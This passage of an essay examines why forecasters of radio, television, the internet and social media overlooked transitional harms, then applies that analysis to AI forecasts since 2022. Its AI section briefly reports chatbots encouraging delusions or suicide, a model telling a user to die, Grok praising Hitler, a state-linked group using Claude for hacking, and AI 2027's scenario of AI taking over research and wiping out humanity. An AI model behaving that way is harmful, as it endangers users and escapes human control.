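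The number of warnings is also a poor guide to the size of the danger. *The representation of adolescent social media use*, a review of British newspaper articles, describes the theory that newspapers amplify such fears by sensationalising them and repeating the same stories. A grader who collected warnings from the press could easily count the same worry many times.

### Would it be better to predict every feared harm?

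According to Orben, psychologists keep returning to the same few subjects: addiction, violence, sex, social connection and empathy. A forecaster could therefore predict problems in all five areas for every new medium with little effort.

This forecaster would do badly even on recall. Of the thirty harms in the tables for the four media, the five standard fears clearly cover only hate crime, incitement to mass violence and the sexual exploitation of children, all from social media. A lenient scorer might add harassment, depression among young people and the fall in turnout after television arrived. Recall is therefore 10% to 20%, lower than the 29% that forecasters achieved for radio and for television. The standard fears are about what media do to the minds and morals of people using them at leisure, especially children, but most of the harms were about money, work and politics. Promoters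 missed Brinkley's remedies, the collapse of RCA's shares and the rigged quiz shows, and a forecaster with only the standard fears would have missed them too.

Adding more items to the list would raise recall but also produce more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of preparing. Suppose a forecaster issues ten warnings about a new medium, and the government spends $20 million preparing for each. Each harm that occurs would cost $150 million without preparation, and preparing prevents that entire loss. If two of the ten warnings are right, the government spends $200 million and saves $300 million. If only one is right, it saves $150 million, for a net loss of $50 million. In this example, it should act on the warnings only if their precision is above about 13% (20/150). The required precision falls as preparation gets cheaper relative to the harm.

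Precautions can also do harm, and an account of a technology's harms should include it. Orben warned in 2020 that British plans to check the ages of people visiting pornography sites would require databases of extremely sensitive information. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which it held because of disputes over their ages. Supporters of age checks can reply that safer methods exist.

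### Warnings that may have worked

People who raise alarms can reply that some harms didn't happen because someone warned of them, as in the imagined case where the authorities kept drones away from airports. The usual real example is the millennium bug. Programmers spent the late 1990s correcting software that stored years as two digits, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

One way to test the reply is to compare places that acted with places that did not. Italy and South Korea spent far less on the millennium bug than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But Italian and Korean companies also used American software that its makers had already corrected, so they benefited from work they had not paid for. The warnings therefore deserve less credit, but still some.

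The evidence on children and media is thinner. In 1935 the CBS network adopted rules for children's programmes that, among other things, forbade making heroes of criminals. Preston was still reporting widespread harm from crime dramas six years later, so either the rules did not work or children were listening to other programmes. Aggression continued after comic books were restricted, but the restrictions may still have had an effect, since aggression might otherwise have grown worse. To find out, a researcher would need a comparison with similar towns where children could still buy the old comics, much as economists compared cities with and without television.

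Orben doubts that policymakers can wait for such evidence. Citing Collingridge's dilemma, she argues that any policy has to be something of a gamble. But she also rejects the opposite rule, that companies must prove a technology harmless before people may use it, because it ignores the benefits the technology would bring in the meantime.

The reply that a warning helped prevent the harm is most convincing when the forecaster said in advance what would prevent it. Ehrlich could not use this reply because he had written that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs" to prevent them. The delegates at Hoover's 1922 radio conference could have used it if Congress had acted on their request. The airwaves might then have stayed clear, and their warning about interference would now look like a false alarm.

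## Why forecasters leave out the years in between

To support the strong claim, a cause must make forecasters miss harms but not benefits. A cause that made them miss both equally would support only the weaker claim that forecasters predict effects badly. The table lists seven possible causes and what each would make a forecaster miss.

| Possible cause | Would it hide harms? | Would it hide benefits? |
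|---|---|---|
| Describing only the single likeliest future | Yes | Yes |
| Overlooking possibilities that nobody has listed | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking abstractly about the distant future | Yes, if people really do this | Yes, if people really do this |
| Picturing the result and not the steps towards it | Yes, those of the transition | Yes, those of the transition |
| Judging by how much one likes the technology | Yes, from people who like it | Yes, from people who dislike it |
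| Having something to sell | Yes | No |
| Studying the device but not the businesses and politics around it | Yes | Yes |

### Many unlikely harms

Suppose a forecaster can think of twelve distinct harms that a new medium might do, each with a 10% chance, and that one harm occurring doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that none of them occurs is 0.9¹², or 28%, so the chance of at least one is 72%.

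Even so, the single most likely future is one with none of the twelve harms. The chance that medical fraud occurs and the other eleven do not, for example, is only about 3%. A forecaster who describes the most likely future will therefore leave out all twelve, and will be wrong 72% of the time.

Harms are rarely independent, though. If one cause produced either all twelve or none, the chance of at least one would be 10%. For a case in between, suppose there is a 20% chance that legislators ignore the new medium for years, and that each harm has a 42% chance if they do and a 2% chance if they don't. Each harm still has a 10% chance overall, and the chance of at least one is 37%. But when legislators fail to act, about five harms occur together on average.

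Engineers call a breakdown of this sort a common-mode failure. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of a nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry, Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. Dependence can instead raise the chance of at least one harm above 72% if the first scandal tends to produce a law that prevents later ones.

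"The Long Boom", which described one future at length, fits this account well. If each of the ten threats in its sidebar had an independent 10% chance of occurring, there was a 65% chance that at least one would. This arithmetic is a weaker explanation for why forecasters leave out harms that were probable from the start. Once American radio stations were selling time to advertisers, somebody was almost bound to advertise worthless medicine on them.

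### Causes that nobody lists

A forecaster could allow for unknown harms by adding "other problems" to the list, but experiments suggest that most people would make this category far too small. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to estimate what share of failures each reason caused.

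One group saw a tree with six named causes and gave 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without the starting system, the ignition or mischief. These students should have given 46.8% to "all other problems", which now included the three missing causes. They gave it only 14.0%, and assigned most of the difference to the causes they could see. The battery's share, for example, was 43%, compared with 26% in the first group.

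Professional mechanics gave "all other problems" 21.5% when the right figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share to that category and the students only about a sixth, although there were only 29 mechanics in the two groups. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found that the main one was that people did not think of the missing causes.

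In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description has a certain "support", meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind:

judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

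Suppose that in 1922 the statement "radio will seriously harm somebody" had a support of 2 and its opposite had a support of 6. The judged probability of harm would be 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. Adding "through quack medicine, propaganda or in some other way" to the statement might raise its support to 4, and the judged probability to 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, although the event is the same.

Doctors make this mistake too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them saw two possible diagnoses and gave "none of the above" a 50% chance. The other half saw the same two plus three more, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined chance of 69%.

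Naming examples does not always make an event seem more likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tested 162 students for *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001) and found that typical examples made almost no difference, while untypical ones lowered the average estimate from 56% to 45%. A forecaster who gave goat glands as an example in 1922 might have made medical fraud on the radio seem less likely.

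The internet surveys fit this account. In 2004, respondents readily accepted the harms that Fox and colleagues listed for them, whereas the American press of the early 1990s, working without a list, missed half the harms outright. The respondents had also seen ten more years of the internet, so the list was not the only difference.

Some harms are harder to list because they build up slowly. Slovic and colleagues note that people had long recognised mining accidents as a harm of coal power, but took much longer to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. Voter turnout also fell gradually after television arrived. The findings of these experiments aren't specific to harms, however, and a forecaster would overlook unlisted benefits for the same reason.

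### Distance and the steps on the way

According to construal-level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space. Someone planning a holiday for next year thinks about relaxing, but the day before leaving they think about packing. If the theory is right, a forecaster looking thirty years ahead would naturally write about peace among nations and leave out the details.

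The theory has a poor replication record. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference talk, reported on an attempt to repeat 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large. Nineteen failed to replicate. Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Distance in time made their thinking more abstract by only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study.

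With an effect size of 0.92, a random person thinking about a distant event would think more abstractly than a random person thinking about a near one about 74% of the time. With an effect size of 0.08, the figure is 52%, barely above chance. Defenders of the theory reply that many of the participants were not paying attention.

Even if the defenders are right, the theory fits the four media badly. Marconi was looking two generations ahead in 1912, yet he described how much power New York State would sell to its neighbours. Licklider and Taylor estimated the hourly cost of using a network that did not exist. Both forecasts were detailed, but Marconi left out how the world would get to the future he described.

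That omission is better described as imagining an outcome without imagining the process that leads to it. In experiments that the psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues discussed in a 1998 article, students preparing for an exam spent a few minutes a day picturing either a good mark or the steps of studying for one. Those who pictured the steps studied more and did better, which suggests that picturing a good mark did not lead the others to think through the steps.

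The experiments were about students' own plans, so they are only suggestive about forecasts of other people's behaviour, but they do resemble Bliven's picture of a world with one orchestra. Picturing only the result would also hide temporary benefits, such as the work early television stations gave local performers.

### Liking the technology

Among technologies in use, risk and benefit should tend to rise together, because people rarely tolerate a technology that is both useless and dangerous. Yet people tend to judge that the more beneficial something is, the less risky it must be. The psychologist Melissa Finucane and her colleagues attribute this to the "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people base both judgements on their overall feeling about a thing.

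In the first experiment in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. Some had only about five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 for these students and −0.12 for the others. This is what one would expect if people rely more on feeling when they have less time to think.

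In the second, more than 200 students in Oregon read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. One passage described nuclear power's good safety record and did not mention its benefits. On a ten-point scale, readers' ratings of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their ratings of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. But the passages shifted the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%.

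Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered participants' ratings of risk by about 0.6 points, but reading about low benefits did not raise them. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither study shows that feeling is the cause. Participants might have reasoned, for example, that a government would not allow a very useful technology to remain dangerous.

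Whatever the mechanism, a forecaster excited about television's benefits would probably underrate its dangers, and one who disliked a technology would underrate its benefits, as Stoll did when he mocked the idea of buying books online. Most people in the early debate about the internet favoured it, so together they would have missed more harms than benefits.

Not every forecaster fits this pattern. Arnheim feared what television would do to people's minds but still thought it could bring nations closer together. The experiments also measured how people rate risks they are asked about, so they cannot explain why nobody thought of some harms at all, such as the rise in theft after television arrived.

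### Having something to sell

Sociologists who study expectations treat forecasts partly as tools for winning support. Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology can become a requirement. Once investors and governments accept the promise, researchers and companies feel obliged to pursue it, and their spending makes it more likely to come true. Promoters who dwell on the harms risk losing this support. Pope, Marconi and Sarnoff had this reason to stress the benefits of the car, wireless and television.

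Researchers with nothing to sell face similar but weaker pressures. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 academic computer scientists in North America who had built systems as part of their research. The interviewees considered unintended consequences important but rarely tried to anticipate them. They had no established method for doing so, and universities rewarded them for publishing quickly. Twenty interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that harms can go unmentioned without anyone deliberately concealing them.

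Having something to sell is the only cause in the table that would lead forecasters to leave out harms but not benefits, so the strong claim depends heavily on it. The best evidence for this cause from the four media is that recall of the internet's harms more than doubled when the search went beyond a collection drawn largely from people with a stake in the internet's success. The comparison is imperfect because the wider search also covered many more predictions, which gave it more chances to find each harm.

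Some people warned about technologies they had a stake in. The editors of Radio Broadcast needed radio to succeed, and Eric Schmidt's company sold the computers that viruses would attack. Incentives can also encourage warnings. Marconi had a commercial reason to predict that cable companies would lose their investment, and politicians can win credit by sharing parents' fears about a new medium. A wish to sell can't explain why critics also missed some harms, such as the trauma of moderators.

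### What the device does not reveal

An engineer who understood radio transmitters perfectly in 1922 could not have predicted from the technology, which was the same in Britain and the United States, who would pay for programmes. In Britain the BBC was funded by a licence fee and carried no advertisements, so nobody could buy time on it to sell remedies. In the United States stations sold time to advertisers, and Brinkley made a fortune.

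By a rough count, eight of the thirty harms in the tables for the four media arose from some form of advertising. They are the advertisements that crowded into radio programmes, Brinkley's remedies, the rigged quiz shows, spam, newspapers' loss of classified advertisements, deceptive online advertising, and the misuse of personal data, which counts twice because it appears in the tables for both the internet and social media.

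However, these harms were no harder to foresee than the others. Six of the eight (75%) were foreseen, fully or in part, by at least one person, as were 23 of all thirty (77%). McLuhan foresaw the threat to newspapers by thinking about how they made their money. A harm's dependence on a business model therefore explains why people who studied only the device missed it, but doesn't make it unforeseeable.

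Political events are harder to predict. A forecaster in 1922 could have written that radio's effect would depend on who ran the stations, but could not have known that Hitler would run Germany's stations in 1933.

Businesses and politics determine benefits too. Parcel companies, for example, prospered because online shops chose to deliver goods to people's homes.

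## AI forecasts and the first years of wide AI use

Wide use of AI began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI systems. Organised forecasting has also grown. Several groups now publish their questions as well as their answers, so anyone can check how much attention they pay to the transition.

### The questions forecasters answer

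In this simple count, capability questions are about when AI will be able to do something, or how well it will do it by a given date. Transitional harm questions are about damage people may suffer while AI spreads. Questions about human extinction and global catastrophe are in neither group.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts, a research group. They asked when AI would reach 45 milestones: 39 tasks (such as folding laundry), four occupations, and two versions of outperforming people at everything. They also asked how much concern 11 potentially harmful scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents gave no dates or probabilities for these scenarios, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge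 that respondents may have rated a scenario as concerning because it was likely or because it would be disastrous. The answers therefore can't be checked as forecasts.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the question about machines that outperform people at every task included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." That instruction makes sense for measuring capability, but transitional harms occur during adoption.

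The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers five or six questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the members as 339 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Their summary of the first three surveys reports forecasts on ten subjects. Three concern capability, and most of the others concern investment and adoption, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI. None directly concerns a harm, though one is the share of adults who will turn to AI for companionship every day.

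Three later surveys from the Forecasting Research Institute were different. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers hiring as well as progress in coding. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is mostly about dates but also covers effects on people's abilities. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is almost entirely about harm. The table counts the subjects in each published summary.

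| Exercise | Capability | Harm on the way |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 45 | 11, rated only for concern |
| LEAP, first three surveys, 2025 | 3 | 0 |
| LEAP on AI research, late 2025 | 1 | 1: fewer jobs for beginners |
| LEAP on timelines, April–May 2026 | 4 | 4: whether people will get better or worse at creative thinking, solving problems, making decisions and forming relationships |
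| LEAP on major risks, May–June 2026 | 0 | 3: a major harmful event, cybercrime, democracies becoming authoritarian |

The AI Impacts survey fits the strong claim well, but the four LEAP summaries together cover eight harm topics and eight benefit topics. On half of LEAP's harm questions, respondents could also forecast a benefit by saying that AI would improve people's abilities.

The website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a small research group, run a yearly forecasting survey open to the public. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the latest edition covers benchmark scores, revenues, how much AI speeds up its developers' work, and public opinion, none of which is a harm. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests why when it says the previous edition helps track a worldview in which automated AI research leads to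 a surge in capabilities "and hence a range of risks to humanity". Anyone who thinks harm follows from capability will naturally forecast capability, but some harms depend more on how many people use a system than on how capable it is.

Experts do worry about the transition when asked about it directly. The 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, named labour market disruption, the weakening of democracy and AI companies' influence over their regulators among their top concerns (CFR, 2026).

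### What the panels expect to go wrong

The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough forecast of 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

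The threshold excludes most of the harms that earlier media caused. Rigged quiz shows, spam and content moderators' trauma would have fallen below it, as would a chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time. The cybercrime question is better suited to measuring transitional harm, because the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) publishes losses every year. Losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

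In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt. Ogburn's theory of cultural lag rests on the same idea. About 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years. In contrast, 85% of respondents to the 2010 Pew survey expected the internet to be mostly good for their own relationships. The questions differ, but experience with social media has probably made experts warier.

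The institute has since begun collecting forecasts from AI models instead of people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026 the median forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by 2050. The models also forecast the cumulative harm from AI-related epidemics, cyber incidents and misbehaving AI systems. Because a model can answer hundreds of questions without tiring, the dashboard could in principle cover many small harms, but one of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

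### Capabilities arrived early

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven prize problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

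The panels also underestimated the pace of progress on more routine measures. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would be 80% reliable on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

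Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, so the people with the most to sell made the best forecasts of capability. In 1995, by contrast, internet enthusiasts such as Negroponte and Chalk expected growth several years too soon.

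These errors matter for harm because governments have less time to prepare than the forecasts suggest. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, experts and superforecasters thought that AI would raise the risk of a man-made epidemic once it had certain laboratory skills, which they expected in 2030 at the earliest. Later tests showed that AI already had some of those skills. The experts also believed that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genes could undo most of that increase in risk. Such screening would need to be working years before the date the experts expected.

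Forecasters who grade themselves on broader predictions have done about as well as earlier futurists. The State of AI Report (2026) grades the 69 forecasts it made in its yearly editions from 2018 to 2025, each for the following twelve months. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48%. This is close to the 44% that Arb Research gave three science fiction writers, though they were predicting at least thirty years ahead.

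### Two essays by Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has published a long essay about the benefits of AI and another about its dangers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he suggested that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten, defeat most diseases and help poor countries catch up. He carefully considered how far slow experiments, clinical trials and human institutions would hold back these benefits, but he said little about harm during the transition because he had chosen to describe a world in which everything goes right.

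In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei described the coming years as a dangerous period that humanity has to get through. He covered AI systems that act against people's wishes, the use of AI by terrorists and by governments seeking power, and economic disruption, including the possible loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also discussed indirect effects, such as people becoming unhealthily attached to AI.

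A researcher who collected only Amodei's first essay would classify him as a promoter who ignores transitional harms, and one who collected only the second would conclude the opposite. His company was selling AI when he wrote both. Warnings can also help a seller, since they may attract customers who value caution or win support for rules that bind competitors. The strong claim depends heavily on sellers keeping quiet about harms, so Amodei's long warning weakens it, at least for AI.

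### AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years in sequence, with numbers. AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and the race between the United States and China leaves little time for safety. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other people slow down and keep control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had tried this before in his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that essay could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years after it.

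Ordinary harms play a small part in the story, and most of the danger comes at the end. The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026, and ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the opposite view in "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). They argued that AI resembles electricity or the internet, and that its effects will take decades to unfold because businesses, laws and habits change slowly. If AI is a normal technology, they wrote, catastrophic risks matter far less than bias, job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press.

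Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave dates but described few everyday harms. Narayanan and Kapoor named many such harms without dating them. Neither gave legislators a warning as specific as the 1937 committee's about the cotton picker.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. It calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario and found that, overall, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's writers had expected the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They had expected OpenAI's annual revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.

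They then used this 65% pace to revise the story's dates. In the story, the takeover of AI research begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Dividing by 0.65 stretches these to 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Another method of averaging gave a pace of 75%, but it gives heavy weight to computing power, the subject of nearly half the individual predictions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they described events as close to on track, and in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they said their own expected dates had moved slightly earlier.

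They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, too. Their main prediction about harm to the public was that 2025 would bring no chatbot misbehaviour as extreme as the incidents of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google model telling a user to die. They acknowledged a possible counterexample from July 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". They did not discuss the lawsuit filed against OpenAI that August by the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The worst allegations of the year concerned long private conversations rather than the strange outbursts they were looking for.

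Narayanan and Kapoor made few checkable predictions. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test, so the prediction still held, but narrowly.

### Warnings from 2018 and 2021

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI over the next five years. The paper predicted automated hacking and cheaper, more convincing fraud, including fraud with imitated voices.

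AI-enabled fraud appeared about when forecasters expected it. In 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from what sounded like his German boss. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked every other participant. The cybercrime losses reported by the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, but they cover every kind of online crime, so they don't measure how much of the rise is due to AI.

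Automated hacking took longer to appear. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. This was more than two years after the period Brundage and his colleagues had considered. They also described a cleaning robot carrying a bomb into a finance ministry and terrorist attacks with swarms of drones. These illustrated what might be possible, so it would be unfair to count them as failed predictions.

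In December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT, Laura Weidinger and her colleagues at Google's DeepMind listed 21 risks from language models in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. One was that users would treat a human-like system as a person and rely on it too much. Another was that people would act on false information in medicine or law. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented, and judges have since found hundreds of similar filings.

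A list of 21 risks is likely to include many real harms, as Ogburn and Gilfillan's list of 150 effects did for radio. But Weidinger and her colleagues did not estimate when each harm would occur or how large it would be, so a court or a hospital could not use their list to decide which risk to prepare for first.

Teachers knew about cheating with AI before the public did. Mike Sharples, a British professor of educational technology, warned in May 2022 that students could use AI to write essays that plagiarism software would not catch. According to The Guardian, British universities recorded almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in the academic year 2023–24, about 5 per thousand students, up from 1.6 the year before. The true number is probably much higher, because such cheating is hard to prove.

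### Jobs

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They thought low-paid office, sales and transport work was most exposed, and put the risk for software developers and writers at about 4%. Language models turned out to be especially good at coding and writing. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers doing writing and similar work on an online marketplace earned about 5% less per month after ChatGPT appeared.

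The clearest sign of a wider effect is among people looking for their first job. People with no more than a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in both 2019 and 2023, but only 7% by late 2025. Some LEAP panellists blamed the drop on AI, and others blamed the economy. Murphy and colleagues note that AI's effect on total employment was still small in 2025.

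In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. Software did become good at reading scans, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Reading scans is only part of the job, and cheaper scans increase the demand for them.

### Chatbots and delusions

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard published an editorial on whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that a conversation with a chatbot feels very much like one with a person, even though the user knows it isn't, and that this contradiction might feed delusions. He had no cases to report, but he gave hypothetical examples, such as a user who becomes convinced that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot.

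By 2025 he was hearing from users and their relatives about cases like those he had imagined. In October that year OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people a week. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure is a guide to how many vulnerable people use it, not how many it harms.

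*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

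Østergaard predicted the harm, how it might happen and who would suffer it, but not when or how often it would occur. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, had already described the danger in 1976. He wrote, from what he had observed, that brief exposure to ELIZA could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Both warnings were available to the forecasters who asked in 2023 when AI would be able to fold laundry.

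### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In 2018 the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that "deepfakes", realistic fake videos and recordings, could swing elections and would be used for sexual abuse. In January 2024, at the start of a year in which about half the world's adults could vote, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI.

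Some deepfakes did appear. That month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. But the counts were small. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election and 11 during the French and European ones. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers identified. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive.

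Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and nobody can count fakes that went unnoticed. The warnings may have helped, since American regulators banned AI voices in automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire case. Still, nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election that year, so the warnings count as a false alarm for now.

The other half of Chesney and Citron's warning, about harm to individuals, was right. A 2019 survey by the company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, almost all made without the consent of the women they showed. In 2024 politicians worried mainly about deepfakes of themselves, but in January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because users were making sexualised images of real people with it.

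An earlier alarm was also premature. In February 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### More results than people can check

Two effects of AI in 2026 surprised most forecasters, and both come from AI producing results faster than people can deal with them. The first is a surge in recorded software security flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI.

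Finding a security flaw helps only if someone fixes it, and many software maintainers are volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers of the affected software had fixed 217 flaws and had received 4,866 others that they had not yet fixed, a repair rate of about 4%.

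Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so if the total has doubled, the number they exploit has doubled too. Hurried repairs can also break systems. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch.

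Brundage and his colleagues had predicted that AI would find flaws, but they were thinking mainly of attackers. An early sign of the backlog appeared in another field in February 2023, when the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories because AI-written submissions had overwhelmed its editors. A forecaster could have asked then who else relies on a few people to read everything that arrives.

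The second effect is on mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected that companies were treating solutions as the goal, when solving a problem is only a stand-in for understanding it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

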